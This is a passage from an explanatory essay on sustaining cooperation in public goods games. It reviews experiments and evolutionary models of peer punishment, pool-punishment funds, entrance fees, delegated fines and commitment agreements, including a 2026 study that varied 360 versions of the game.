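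Members could also punish those who fail to punish. *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment to maintain the commons* (2012) tested a rule under which contributors who did not punish paid the same fine as free-riders. Punishing non-punishers usually costs individuals extra, because they have more people to punish, but an institution funded by a single tax can avoid the extra cost.

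### Longer games

Ten rounds may be too few to judge punishment, since most of its costs come early and its benefits come later. If the free-rider in the example starts contributing fully after the first round and would otherwise never have contributed, the group gains 108 tokens over the next nine rounds and 588 over the next 49. The initial punishment costs 24 tokens in both cases.

Gächter, Renner and Sefton (2008) kept groups together for 50 rounds. In these groups, the option to punish raised both contributions and earnings, Engelmann and Nikiforakis report. Gächter's explanation, quoted in Bryner's *Threat of Punishment Works, Study Suggests*, is that potential free-riders learn the group has punishers and behave accordingly, so members rarely have to punish anyone. Earnings fell in the last round. National Geographic's *Why punishment is worth it in the end* attributes this to players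 who tried to get away with free-riding and others who could now punish without consequences.

Engelmann and Nikiforakis object that the players had only limited ways to punish. This matters because a member who can retaliate against a punisher may start a feud. Dreber and colleagues' players could retaliate, and some pairs kept punishing each other until both had lost heavily. Kamei and Tabero (2025), in *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games*, still call it well known that peer punishment often fails to improve efficiency. The 50-round result shows that a long game can make punishment worthwhile, but not how often it does so under other rules.

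### Testing 360 versions of the game

Most of these experiments changed one or two features of the game and held the rest constant, so when two of them disagree, it is hard to tell which of their many differences is responsible. In a study published in *Science* in April 2026, Alsobay and colleagues varied 14 features at once. Groups had between 2 and 20 members and played between 1 and 30 rounds. Only some could chat, reward one another or see what the others earned. The marginal per capita return ranged from 0.06 to 0.7, and a coin spent on punishment removed between one and four coins from the target.

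In the first wave, the researchers spread 320 versions evenly over the possible combinations and ran each once. In the second, they drew 40 new versions at random and ran each 8 to 12 times. They paired each version that allowed punishment with an otherwise identical version that did not.

In the first wave, average contributions were seven percentage points higher with punishment, yet normalized efficiency fell from 0.71 to 0.63. The four-member example helps explain why. In that group, the same rise in contributions adds 5.6 tokens to the pool and 3.4 to total earnings, but a single punishment point per round destroys 4 tokens, which more than cancels the gain.

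The high starting point also limits the benefit of punishment, since a group at 0.71 without punishment can gain at most 0.29 from better cooperation. Fehr and Gächter's stable groups contributed only 38% of their endowment without punishment, and their reshuffled groups 19%, so both had much more to gain.

Effects varied widely around the averages from one version to another. To estimate effects in the first wave, Alsobay and colleagues sorted similar versions into 20 clusters. Punishment raised efficiency by 43% in the most favourable cluster (from 0.56 to 0.80) and lowered it by 44% in the least favourable (from 0.78 to 0.44). They did not need clusters in the second wave because each version had several groups. Effects in that wave ranged from a 29% gain (0.63 to 0.81) to a 44% loss (0.72 to 0.40).

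These extremes probably exaggerate how much the true effect varies, because the highest and lowest of 20 uncertain estimates are likely to be partly due to luck. The researchers calculate that real differences between versions account for only about 34% of the variation in the first wave's estimates and 37% in the second's, and that sampling error accounts for the rest. Their tests on the two waves combined still indicate that the effect of punishment varies between versions by more than chance would produce.

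### Predicting when punishment helps

If the differences are systematic, results from one set of games should help predict results from another. Alsobay and colleagues trained several statistical models on the first wave and used them to predict how efficient groups with punishment would be in the second. The models' inputs were the features of each version of the game and the efficiency of the same version without punishment. A designer who has measured a baseline and is considering adding punishment would have the same information.

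The most accurate model was a form of linear regression that allows pairs of features to interact and shrinks weak effects towards zero. It explained 53% of the variation in the new results, relative to always guessing the first wave's average. Fifty-three academics and 500 members of the public did the same task. The academics' average forecast explained 2% of the variation and the public's explained 5%, and no individual beat the model.

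The size of the model's lead is uncertain because there were only 20 versions to predict, and the 95% confidence interval for its advantage over the academics' average forecast just includes zero. The 53% refers to how efficient groups were with punishment, not to how much punishment changed their efficiency, so some of the model's success may come from predicting which groups would do well with or without punishment.

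To find out which features the model relied on, the researchers shuffled the values of one feature at a time among the second-wave versions and measured how much worse the predictions became.

| Feature | Increase in prediction error when shuffled | Effect on efficiency with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Members can chat | 60% | Positive |
| Money starts in the pool, and members may withdraw it | 18% | Depends on other features |
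| Number of rounds | 11.5% | Depends on other features |
| Members can reward one another | 4.6% | Positive |
| Deduction per coin spent on punishment | About 0% | No clear effect |

Communication is more than three times as important as any other feature by this measure. The experiment can't show why, but Alsobay and colleagues suggest that members who talk can agree on what everyone should contribute and whom to punish. Talking may also prevent several members from punishing the same person more than necessary. However, communication promotes cooperation even without punishment. The model took this into account through the twin's efficiency, but in the first wave that figure usually came from a single group and was noisy, so part of the general benefit of talking may show up as a benefit to punishment.

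In Alsobay and colleagues' games, extra rounds made punishment more effective only when members could chat, and less so if they could also see one another's earnings. Seeing earnings may discourage people from punishing by showing them that free-riders or non-punishers earn more, or it may help those who want to retaliate. A longer game did make punishment worthwhile in the 50-round experiment, but that experiment used one set of rules and lasted 20 rounds longer than any of Alsobay and colleagues' games. They measured the average effect of extra rounds over many settings. A designer can't count on a long game alone to make punishment worthwhile.

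Alsobay and colleagues also tried an opt-out version of the game, in which the tokens start in the pool and members choose how many to take out. The possible payoffs are the same as in the opt-in version. Opting out made punishment more effective when members could withdraw any amount, but less effective when they had to withdraw everything or nothing. Showing everyone's earnings made the improvement smaller and the reduction larger.

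The price of punishment hardly mattered for prediction, even though researchers have studied it extensively. Perhaps the surrounding conditions matter more, or perhaps the model fitted chance patterns in the first wave that did not carry over to the second. The result covers only deductions of one to four coins per coin spent, so it doesn't imply that a token fine would deter anyone.

A higher marginal per capita return consistently helped, but too little to improve the predictions much. The welfare formula implies that it should help, because at a given group size a higher return lets each extra token contributed offset the cost of more punishment.

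### Deciding whether to allow it

Before letting members punish one another, a designer should make sure that contributing benefits the group, because members will enforce whatever norm they hold, and the designer may have chosen the wrong one. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (2017) found that punishment could enforce contributions even in a game where contributing was inefficient.

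Peer punishment is most promising in a group that contributes little at first, will stay together for many rounds and can talk. Members also need an accurate record of who contributed, since errors would lead them to punish contributors. The record should show contributions but preferably not earnings, at least in a long game with communication. All of Alsobay and colleagues' participants came from two online recruitment services, so their model offers little guidance on places where antisocial punishment is common. A short trial in the population of interest would be more informative.

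A designer should judge whether punishment is succeeding by comparing the tokens it destroys with the extra earnings from higher contributions. An early loss is normal, as in Fehr and Gächter's stable groups. But if members punish as heavily in the eighth round as in the second, the threat is not working and punishment is still destroying tokens.

The designer should also look at who receives the points. In the reanalysis of the 16 cities, contributions were higher where a larger share of punishers punished only free-riders. It is a warning sign if a growing share of points goes to members who gave as much as their punishers, especially if low contributors no longer give more after being punished. If members still contribute generously but fewer of them punish each instance of free-riding, second-order free-riding is the more likely problem, and contributions may stay high for some time before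 they fall.

Almaatouq, who co-wrote the study, warns in MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026) of a large gap between these games and settings such as vaccination or recycling. He advises policymakers to run experiments in the setting they care about. A designer with many groups could allow punishment in a randomly chosen half and compare what the two halves earn after subtracting all punishment costs.

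## Handing punishment to an institution

A group can pay a common body to fine free-riders by a fixed rule instead of having members punish one another. A free-rider then has no particular member to retaliate against. However, the group must pay for the body even when everyone contributes. In the four-member example, the contributors' punishment of the free-rider cost the group 24 tokens, but only once. A fund that takes 1 token per member per round costs the group as much in six rounds.

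Most of the theory of such bodies comes from evolutionary models, and paid experiments with people have tested parts of it.

### Pool punishment

Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2011), in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons*, modelled a simple institution of this kind, which they call pool punishment. With the values they use in their simulations, a round for five players goes as follows:

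1. Each player decides whether to take part. Those who stay out earn 1 unit elsewhere.
2. Participants who support the fund pay 0.7 units into it before play.
3. Each participant contributes 1 unit or nothing. The game triples every contribution and divides it among the other participants, so contributors get nothing back from their own unit.
4. The fund fines each free-rider 0.7 units for every member who paid in. In a stricter version, it also fines members who contributed but did not pay in.

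Suppose four members contribute and pay into the fund. The table shows what the fifth earns.

| Fifth member's choice | Fund fines only free-riders | Fund also fines non-payers |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute and pay in | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Contribute, but do not pay in | 2.0 | −0.8 |
| Neither | 0.2 | 0.2 |

If the fund fines only free-riders and the other four members pay into it, the fifth does best by contributing to the public good but not to the fund. Other players copy this, and as fewer people pay in, the fine shrinks until free-riding is profitable again. When copying is strong and random switches are rare, everyone pays into the fund only a seventh of the time. If the fund also fines those who don't pay into it, paying becomes the best choice, and everyone does so practically all the time.

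Peer punishers can't protect themselves in the same way, because while everyone contributes, a second-order free-rider looks exactly like a punisher. In the model, fining second-order free-riders therefore makes almost no difference to peer punishers, who prevail about 94% of the time in a population of 100 either way. Pool punishers pay into a fund before each round, which exposes non-payers even when everyone contributes. When both kinds of punishment are available, fining second-order free-riders changes the winner from peer punishers to pool punishers.

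This stability uses up 70% of what the group gains by cooperating. When everyone contributes and pays into the fund, each member earns 1.3 units, compared with 2 if everyone contributed without a fund and 1 for a player who stays out. The 70% figure follows from the assumed fee. If a fee of 0.1 could finance the same fines, members would earn 1.9 and the fifth member would still do best to pay.

### Why it helps if members can stay out

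Both kinds of punishment spread in the model only if players can refuse to take part. In a compulsory game, a fund has trouble getting started because a lone payer among four free-riders ends with −1.7 units, while each free-rider ends with 0.05. If everyone paid, the fund would hold up against a single free-rider. But free-riding is still risk-dominant by the shortcut from the first section, since the payers' earnings add up to −1.0 and the free-riders' to 0.5.

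In *Via Freedom to Coercion*, Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues (2007) had already found a way around this problem for peer punishment. When free-riding is common, the pool is nearly empty, so people do better by staying out for a small, certain income. Once most people stay out, the few groups that form are small. In Hauert and colleagues' game, contributors share in the return on their own contribution, so with a multiplier of 3 and only two participants, each gets back 1.5 units for every unit contributed. This removes the dilemma, so contributors become common and groups grow until free-riding again earns more than contributing.

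Without punishment, this cycle repeats indefinitely. But whenever groups become small, punishers can spread, because they have few free-riders to punish and punishing reduces their payoff only slightly. Once punishers are common, free-riders can't easily return. In a population of 100, punishers prevailed 72% of the time when people could stay out, while free-riders prevailed almost all the time when everyone had to take part. Punishing people for staying out reduced the punishers' share to 40%, because it makes universal free-riding harder to escape.

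Pool punishment begins to spread a little differently. In Sigmund and colleagues' game, even a small group faces a dilemma, because contributors get nothing back from their own unit. But if two players who pay into the punishment fund happen to meet while everyone else stays out of the game, they earn 1.3 units each, compared with 1 for those who stay out, and others copy them.

The argument applies only where people can do without the public good. Hauert and colleagues mention the climate as a case where nobody can opt out.

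### Charging an entrance fee

A group that can exclude people has a simpler way to finance its institution. In *The take-it-or-leave-it option allows small penalties to overcome social dilemmas*, Sasaki, Brännström and colleagues analysed a model in which players pay a fee to enter the game, and those who don't pay get nothing from the pool. In *The Evolution of Cooperation Through Institutional Incentives and Optional Participation*, Sasaki (2013) has the fee go to the sanctioning institution, so members can no longer benefit from enforcement while leaving others to finance it.

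The option to stay out also reduces the fine the institution needs. Suppose the institution sets aside a fine of 0.25 units per participant and divides the total among the free-riders. In a group of five, a lone free-rider loses 1.25 units, more than the 1 unit saved by not contributing. If all five free-ride, each loses only 0.25 units, and nobody has a reason to change. With compulsory participation, a group in which everyone contributes or everyone free-rides therefore stays that way. The institution would have to raise the fine above 1 unit per participant to convert a population of free-riders.

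If people can stay out, they leave a game full of free-riders, who pay the fee and the fine and receive nothing. Contributors can then restart the game, and free-riders can't displace them as long as a lone free-rider loses more than 1 unit, which requires a penalty just above 0.2 per participant. In general, letting people stay out lowers the required penalty per participant from c, the cost of contributing, to c/n, where n is the group size. The fee has to stay below what members gain from full cooperation, and the population may swing widely between contributing, free-riding and staying out before it settles.

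Bravo and Squazzoni (2013), in *Exit, Punishment and Rewards in Commons Dilemmas*, tested fines and voluntary participation with 144 people. Contributing cost a player 10 units and gave the other five group members a total of 20 units. Free-riders paid a fine of 5 units. Players who had to take part contributed 55% of the time. When players could leave, those who stayed contributed 45% of the time, and average earnings were also lower.

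With only 24 people in each condition, the difference is uncertain. The experiment's most important departure from Sasaki and colleagues' model is that its fine of 5 is too small to deter someone who saves 10 by free-riding, even in a group where everyone else contributes. The result suggests that letting people leave won't make such a small fine effective, but the experiment doesn't test whether it helps when the fine is large enough to deter free-riding in an established group. People also left less often than the model would suggest, in only 15% of decisions.

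### Whether people choose sanctions

*Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (Gürerk, 2007) describes an experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, first published in 2006. The 84 participants were divided into populations of 12, and before each of 30 rounds they chose either a group with sanctions or a group without. Members of the group with sanctions paid to punish or reward one another, and no central body was involved. The experiment therefore shows whether people will accept peer sanctions, but not whether they would finance an institution.

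In the first round, only 37% of participants chose the group with sanctions, and they earned less than the others because of heavy punishment. From the fifth round, high contributors in that group earned more than free-riders in the group without sanctions. By the last round, 93% had chosen sanctions, and they contributed 19.4 of their 20 tokens on average. The few people in the other group contributed nothing.

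Cooperative people were quicker to accept sanctions, which explains part of the gap between the groups. But individuals also changed their behavior when they entered the group with sanctions. Eighty percent raised their contributions, and 63% started punishing at once. In a later experiment, Gürerk found that people were less reluctant to join, and wasted less on early punishment, if they had first seen how earlier participants fared. A designer can use this by showing new members the record of an established group.

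In *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated the original experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. In five of the laboratories, a large majority chose sanctions in the last round, and they contributed and earned significantly more than those who did not. In Oxford only 64% chose sanctions, and in Oxford and Warsaw the earnings advantage of those who chose them was not statistically significant.

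### Paying for a police force

Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012) tested Sigmund and colleagues' predictions in *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*. They let groups of five finance a fund called the police. A player could stay out and receive €0.40, or take part and contribute €0.50 to a pool that the researchers multiplied by 3.1. Supporting the police cost another €0.50 per round, and each supporter added €1 to every free-rider's fine. After ten rounds, the researchers extended the fines to contributors who had not paid for punishment.

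In groups where the police were the only form of punishment, few people paid for them at first. Most people paid once non-payers faced fines. Free-riding fell, but earnings also fell by about a third. Each player earns €1.05 per round if everyone contributes and nobody pays for punishment, but only €0.55 if everyone also pays for the police. That is just €0.15 more than a player earns by staying out.

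Other groups could use both the police and peer punishment. In their last ten rounds, with non-payers fined, a majority paid for the police 87.5% of the time, and peer punishment almost disappeared. The result fits the model, but "prefer" in the paper's title is a strong word for it, because the researchers imposed the fines, and with four others paying, a player who kept the €0.50 stood to lose €4. The players would have earned more by abandoning the police together, but a player who did so alone would have lost money. *On the long-run efficacy of punishments and recommendations*, a later study of public goods games, cites evidence that people tend to prefer informal peer punishment when a formal system is costly.

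Before the fines on non-payers began, players used the police slightly more than peer punishment, although the model predicts the opposite. Most players also contributed throughout, so the experiment does not show that a fund can rescue a group in which cooperation has already collapsed.

A group can also centralize punishment without setting up a fund. In *Building the Leviathan*, Gross, Méder and colleagues (2016) let group members transfer their punishment power to one another. Contributors who did not want to punish gave their power to members who did, and these groups sustained cooperation where ordinary peer punishment failed.

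### Delegating the fine

Goeschl, Haberl and Soldà (2023), in *How to Organize Monitoring and Punishment*, separately varied who organized punishment and who organized the monitoring it depends on. Groups of four played five rounds with 10 tokens each and a marginal per capita return of 0.4. Every player also had a deposit of 6 tokens. A contribution below 8 tokens counted as too low, and monitoring revealed any given player's contribution two thirds of the time.

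The group's rule determined what happened to a low contributor who was caught. Under self-punishment, the player decided whether to give up the deposit. Under peer punishment, each member who had paid for monitoring could take 2 tokens from the deposit. Under delegated punishment, the player automatically lost the entire 6-token deposit if at least one member had paid for monitoring.

Delegated punishment produced the highest contributions and the highest earnings after costs, whoever organized the monitoring. Peer punishment raised contributions above those in groups without monitoring, but it did not raise earnings. The comparison favored peer punishment in one respect, because punishing cost nothing and members could not punish high contributors. Delegation added certainty, since a caught free-rider did not have to guess how many members would choose to punish.

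Even so, the fine was too small to deter a purely selfish player. Contributing 8 tokens instead of none costs a player 4.8 tokens, while a fine of 6 with a two-thirds chance of detection costs 4 on average. The result therefore depends partly on people's willingness to follow a standard.

Central monitoring was less successful than voluntary monitoring. It required all four members to pay 1 token in every round, whereas under voluntary monitoring one payer was enough to trigger the automatic fine, so groups with voluntary monitoring earned more. Second-order free-riding does little harm when one member's payment is enough, but the group has no protection if everyone waits for somebody else to pay.

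### Weak enforcement, and what happens when it stops

Mekvabishvili (2023), in *Weak and Strong Formal Institutions in Resolving Social Dilemmas*, compared institutions that nearly always fined the low contributors they caught with institutions that rarely did. Groups of four in Georgia, mostly students, played ten rounds in which a central mechanism inspected each player with a probability of 90%. Anyone caught contributing less than the full 20 tokens had a 90% chance of being fined twice the shortfall in some groups and a 10% chance in others.

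Withholding a token gained a player 0.625 tokens. The expected fine was 1.62 tokens under strong enforcement and 0.18 under weak enforcement, so free-riding was profitable only under weak enforcement. Weakly enforced groups still contributed 82% of their endowment, compared with 92% in strongly enforced groups. But contributions under weak enforcement declined steadily after the fourth round, while those under strong enforcement rose. Ten rounds are probably too few to show how far contributions would eventually fall under weak enforcement.

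The fines then stopped for another ten rounds, and contributions collapsed to a similarly low level in both sets of groups. Mekvabishvili concludes that fines of either strength crowd out people's own motivation to cooperate. But contributions would also have collapsed if people had been contributing only because of the fines. Crowding out means that people contribute less than they would have if nobody had ever fined them, so testing for it requires a comparison with groups that never had an institution. Central punishment may even make people more generous elsewhere. Mekvabishvili cites an experiment by Stagnaro and colleagues (2017) in which people who had played under it were more generous in a different game afterwards.

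An institution that stays in place can sustain cooperation with few fines. *The dynamics of human behavior in the public goods game* (Dong, Zhang and Tao, 2016) analysed 50-round games in which an institution fined one member of each four-person group per round. Contributions remained well above those in groups without fines and declined only slightly. A player's next contribution depended on what that player and the others had just contributed, and having just paid a fine made no significant difference. Dong and colleagues conclude that the possibility of a fine is enough to raise contributions.

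They also found no significant evidence that players copied the highest earner in their group, which is another reason to be cautious about the copying rule in the evolutionary models.

### What an institution needs

Every institution described here needs a record of who contributed. Pool punishment also needs a record of who paid into the fund, and an entrance fee works only if the group can withhold the benefits from people who have not paid. The records need not be perfect, but errors raise the fine needed to deter free-riding. As with antisocial punishment, deterrence depends on the difference between the expected fines for free-riding and for contributing, which has to exceed 12 tokens in the four-member example. With perfect records, a fine just above 12 is enough. If the institution catches only two thirds of free-riders, the fine has to exceed 18, and if it also fines one contributor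 in six by mistake, the fine has to exceed 24.

Members usually pay for the institution through a tax, a fee or a monitoring charge. When everyone complies and no fines are due, the institution is worth its cost only if the charge per member is less than (r − 1) times the increase in the average contribution, where r is the multiplier. With a multiplier of 1.6, raising contributions from 38% of the endowment, the average in Zelmer's meta-analysis, to 100% justifies a charge of up to 7.5 tokens per round. If contributions start at the 73% that Alsobay and colleagues measured, the limit is 3.2 tokens. Fines can cover some of the cost, but they bring in less as compliance rises.

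Members of a pool-punishment scheme can stop paying into the punishment fund while still contributing to the public good, so trouble should appear first in payments to the fund. A designer who watches only contributions will notice it too late. If contributions fall while inspections continue, as in Mekvabishvili's weakly enforced groups, this suggests that members have stopped believing in the penalty. An institution can also fail even when everyone contributes, if it costs so much that members would earn as much without it. Before closing an institution that seems to have succeeded, the designer should suspend fines in a few groups and see whether members keep contributing.

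## Letting members seek commitments from one another

Members can also agree on a penalty before anyone decides whether to contribute. One or more members propose that everyone contribute, and anyone who accepts but then contributes nothing pays a fine. Because the fine applies only to those who break the agreement, contributors don't risk antisocial punishment. But members who refuse the agreement can't be fined either, so the proposers need another way to deal with them. The evidence on these agreements comes from evolutionary models, most of them by Han and colleagues.

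### Agreements between two players

Han, Pereira and Santos (2012), in *The Emergence of Commitments and Cooperation*, began with the prisoner's dilemma. In their example, cooperating costs a player 1 unit and gives the partner 2. A proposer pays an arrangement cost, ε, and asks the partner to commit to cooperating. If the partner refuses, the two do not play. A partner who accepts and then defects pays the proposer a penalty, δ. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 4, the population spent 77% of the time in the state where everyone proposes and 19% in the state where everyone refuses agreements and defects.

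That model left out commitment free-riders, who cooperate when somebody else proposes an agreement but never propose one themselves. *Good Agreements Make Good Friends* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2013) added them, and they set the tightest limit on the arrangement cost, ε. In the same example, proposers are risk-dominant over unconditional free-riders if ε is below 2 units, but over commitment free-riders only if it is below two thirds of a unit. The second limit is lower because a commitment free-rider gets the full benefit of the agreement and leaves the proposer to bear the arrangement cost, whereas an unconditional free-rider gains nothing because the proposer refuses to play. To deter fake committers, who accept and then defect, the penalty must exceed 1 + 0.75ε.

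Proposers can defend themselves by asking the partner to pay half the arrangement cost and refusing to play if the partner declines. This raises the limit on ε from two thirds of a unit to 2 units and lowers the required penalty to 1 + 0.25ε. Han and colleagues found that sharing the cost is slightly counterproductive only when agreements cost almost nothing, because some partners then turn down a good agreement to avoid a trivial charge.

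### An agreement in a group

Han, Pereira and Lenaerts, in *Evolution of Commitment and Level of Participation in Public Goods Games*, extended the model to groups. A round goes as follows:

1. One or more members propose that everyone contribute.
2. The others accept or refuse. Proposers count as committed.
3. If at least F members have committed, the game goes ahead. The proposers contribute and split the arrangement cost equally among themselves. If fewer than F have committed, the proposers refuse to play, and nobody pays or earns anything.
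4. Each member who committed but did not contribute pays δ, and the proposers share the money.

If a group contains no proposers, it plays the ordinary game without any agreement.

The table shows what happens when four proposers meet a fifth member of each type. The multiplier is 3, the contribution is 1 unit, the arrangement cost is 0.5, the penalty is 4 and the participation threshold is four. Earnings are gains compared with not playing.

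| Fifth member | What this member does | Fifth member earns | Each of the four proposers earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | Proposes, and contributes if enough members commit | 1.90 | 1.90 |
| Unconditional contributor | Accepts and always contributes, but never proposes | 2.00 | 1.88 |
| Commitment free-rider | Accepts and contributes if somebody proposes, otherwise contributes nothing | 2.00 | 1.88 |
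| Unconditional free-rider | Refuses and contributes nothing | 2.40 | 1.28 |
| Fake committer | Accepts and contributes nothing | −1.60 | 2.28 |

The penalty makes fake commitment a bad choice, but the unconditional free-rider earns more than anyone else in the table. Proposers can still displace unconditional free-riders, because a group with two or more of these free-riders never reaches the threshold and everyone in it earns nothing. By the shortcut from the first section, earnings over all possible groups add up to 3.2 for proposers and 2.4 for unconditional free-riders.

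When participation is compulsory, the proposers can contribute nothing if too few members commit, which has the same result as refusing to play. Seeking commitments therefore has an advantage over the voluntary schemes in the previous section, which work only where people can do without the public good.

### Why free-riding keeps returning

Commitments do not sustain cooperation permanently in this model, because people who contribute without proposing earn slightly more than proposers do. As others copy these contributors, proposers disappear. With no agreements in place, a free-rider among four unconditional contributors earns 2.4 units, while each contributor earns 1.4. Free-riders then take over and remain dominant until proposers return.

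How long that takes depends on the kind of free-rider. Han and colleagues calculated the probabilities for the values in the table when comparing this arrangement with centrally arranged agreements. A single proposer takes over a population of fake committers with a probability of about 98%, since a lone proposer in a group with four of them collects 16 units in penalties. The probability is 22% against commitment free-riders, who contribute as soon as somebody proposes. It is only 2.2% against unconditional free-riders, because a proposer gains nothing until there are enough other proposers in the same group.

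The population therefore spends 42% of its time with everyone proposing commitments and 36% with everyone free-riding unconditionally. Unconditional contributors account for 13%, commitment free-riders for 7% and fake committers for 2%. Members earn about 1.06 units on average, a little over half of the 2 units each would earn if everyone always contributed without an agreement. They still earn far more than in the same game without commitments, where the population almost never leaves universal free-riding.

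The harm done by members who accept but never propose may partly result from assuming that members rarely switch strategies at random, so that no more than two strategies are ever present at once. *When agreement-accepting free-riders are a necessary evil for the evolution of cooperation* drops that assumption in the two-player game. If proposers do not know beforehand who will accept, they need these members to help isolate the free-riders who refuse. A designer who sees many members accepting agreements and few proposing them should not rush to remove the accepters.

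### What an agreement may cost

Commitment free-riders set the main limit on the arrangement cost in groups too. Proposers are risk-dominant over them when

ε ≤ c × (r − 1) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N)

where c is the contribution. The sum in the denominator appears because proposers split the cost, so a lone proposer pays all of ε, two pay half each, and so on.

For the group of five, the limit is 0.88 units. The group gains 10 units when everyone contributes, so it would benefit even from an agreement costing several times the limit, but members who copy the highest earner would stop proposing one that expensive. In the four-member game from the first section, with 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6, full contribution gains the group 48 tokens, but the arrangement cost must stay below 5.8. The problem gets worse in larger groups. With 20 members and a multiplier of 3, the possible gain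 is 40 units and the limit is 0.56.

Han and colleagues found that cooperation and average earnings both rise as the arrangement cost falls. With a multiplier of 4 and an arrangement cost of 0.25, the population consisted of proposers of one kind or another about two thirds of the time. If the arrangement cost is extremely high and the public good is productive, the population can earn less than it would if nobody could propose agreements.

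### How large the penalty must be

For proposers to be risk-dominant over fake committers in the group of five, the penalty must be at least 0.19 + 0.22ε, where ε is the arrangement cost. At a cost of 0.5, that is 0.30 units, which is too small to deter a member who weighs the payoffs. By not contributing, a committed member saves 1 unit and loses 0.6 from the pool, a net gain of 0.4 before the penalty. Proposers still do well in the model because they receive the penalties, which makes others more likely to copy them.

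A designer should use the higher figure if the people or AI agents involved may work out their best choice. In the four-member game, the penalty should then be above 12 tokens, the same threshold as for an institution's fine. It should be higher still if fake committers sometimes escape the penalty.

Raising the penalty above a certain level hardly increases cooperation. In the example, fake committers already account for only 2% of the time. Most of the remaining free-riding comes from members who refuse the agreement or live in a population where nobody proposes one, and neither group pays the penalty. Reducing the arrangement cost would help more, perhaps by giving members a standard agreement to reuse.

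Very large penalties may also do harm that these models leave out. Pereira, Han and Lopes (2021) warn in *Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals* that excessive penalties could make cooperative people unwilling to bear the cost of forming agreements. In the group model, nobody breaks an agreement by accident, so contributors have no reason to fear the penalty.

### How many members must agree

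Treaties commonly have participation thresholds. As Han and colleagues note, the Kyoto Protocol on climate change needed ratification by at least 55 parties before it took effect, and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer needed 11. Some treaties require every negotiating party to join.

In the model, the number of refusals that proposers tolerate must be smaller than r − 1, where r is the multiplier. In every mixed group that goes ahead, a proposer and a free-rider draw the same share from the pool, but only the proposer has contributed. Proposers make up for this only in groups with no free-riders, where each receives r units. If proposers go ahead despite up to m refusals, they contribute in m + 1 kinds of group, so r must exceed m + 1.

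With a multiplier of 3, proposers can accept one refusal, whether the group has five or 20 members. With a multiplier of 4, they can accept two. In the four-member game, where the multiplier is 1.6, everyone has to agree.

A higher arrangement cost can also require a higher threshold. With five members and a multiplier of 2.2, a threshold of four is enough while the arrangement cost is below 0.44 units. Between 0.44 and 0.53, proposers have to insist that all five members commit. Above 0.53, commitment free-riders defeat proposers at any threshold.

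Han and colleagues then let proposers with all five thresholds compete in the same population. The most common threshold was often an intermediate one. It rose as the multiplier fell or the arrangement cost grew, but the size of the penalty barely affected it. An intermediate threshold can win because it lets agreements form while proposers are still rare. Four proposers are much more likely than five to end up in the same group by chance. A high threshold protects proposers better once they are common, but it makes them slower to displace free-riders.

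All of this assumes that every member ought to contribute the same amount. Ogbo, Elgarig and Han (2020), in *Evolution of Coordination in Pairwise and Multi-player Interactions via Prior Commitments*, studied firms that earn most as a group when some adopt one technology and others adopt another. An agreement between such firms also has to compensate those that take the less profitable role, and its success depends heavily on how it divides the benefits.

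### Refusing to play or restricting access

If an agreement needs everyone's consent, one member can block it by refusing. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2014), in *Avoiding or Restricting Defectors in Public Goods Games?*, compared this rule with an alternative in which the proposers always go ahead but pay extra to restrict access to the public good for anyone who has not committed. Countries do something similar when they restrict trade with states that stay outside an environmental treaty.

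Suppose the arrangement costs 0.25 units and the restriction another 0.5, and that a non-committer gets only a quarter of a committed member's share. Four proposers and one free-rider produce 12 units. Each proposer receives 2.82 and keeps 1.64 after paying the contribution and a quarter of both costs, while the free-rider gets 0.71. If the rule had required unanimity, all five would have earned nothing.

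With these values and a multiplier of 3, the population spent 70% of its time with proposers who restricted access. The figure for proposers who insisted on unanimity was 64%. But when non-committers kept half a share instead of a quarter, the figure for restricting access fell to 36%, and the population spent half its time with unconditional free-riders.

According to the paper's formula, in a group of five with a multiplier of 3, a restriction must leave non-committers with no more than about 43% of a full share to be better than refusing to play, even if the restriction costs nothing. Shutting them out completely is worth paying up to 3.3 units, more than three members contribute in total.

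Larger groups have more reason to restrict access. If each member has a 5% chance of refusing, a group of five agrees unanimously 77% of the time, and a group of 20 only 36% of the time. Proposers in a larger group can also split the cost of restriction among more people. In the model, restriction did better in sufficiently large groups even when it was expensive.

The choice also depends on the good. A group that shares a computing service can easily limit access for members who have not committed. Neighbours who pay for flood protection can hardly leave one house unprotected, so they may have to rely on a threshold.

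### Agreements that last many rounds

When an agreement covers several rounds and a committed member fails to contribute in the first, the proposers can either end the agreement and claim their compensation or carry on with the members who do contribute. In the group of five with a multiplier of 3, four contributors still gain 1.4 units each per round before arrangement costs, which they give up if they end the agreement. But the fake committer gains 2.4 units in every round that the agreement continues.

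Han and colleagues gave proposers a second threshold, the minimum number of members who must actually contribute for the agreement to continue. With an arrangement cost of 0.25 and a multiplier of 3, the most successful proposers required four members to commit. They did best to continue with fewer than four contributors in agreements of fewer than about ten rounds, and to insist on four contributors as well only in agreements of more than about 40 rounds. Stricter enforcement makes sense in a long agreement because a fake committer has longer to exploit it.

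The round numbers deserve little weight. In the paper's description of the model, lenient proposers do not claim compensation, but the payoff formulas include it for them.

Strictness is also riskier if people make mistakes. In *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements*, Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues (2015) studied long two-player agreements and found that when an agreement failed, the successful strategies took revenge by defecting for the remaining rounds. If players could instead pay to apologize and be forgiven, agreements could survive even frequent mistakes, provided the apology cost enough to be sincere. *When agreement-accepting free-riders are a necessary evil* finds that if apologies are too cheap, members who accept agreements without proposing them exploit the proposers, and cooperation falls. A group that expects honest errors could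 therefore let a member who missed a contribution pay a substantial sum and stay in the agreement.

### Commitment compared with punishment

In the two-player game, Han and colleagues found that commitments achieved high cooperation with much smaller penalties than peer punishment. At a cost of about 0.05 units, punishers had to impose a loss of about 14 units to match the cooperation that commitment proposers achieved. When the cost was high, punishment did better, because commitment free-riders displaced the proposers but punishers could still deter these free-riders.

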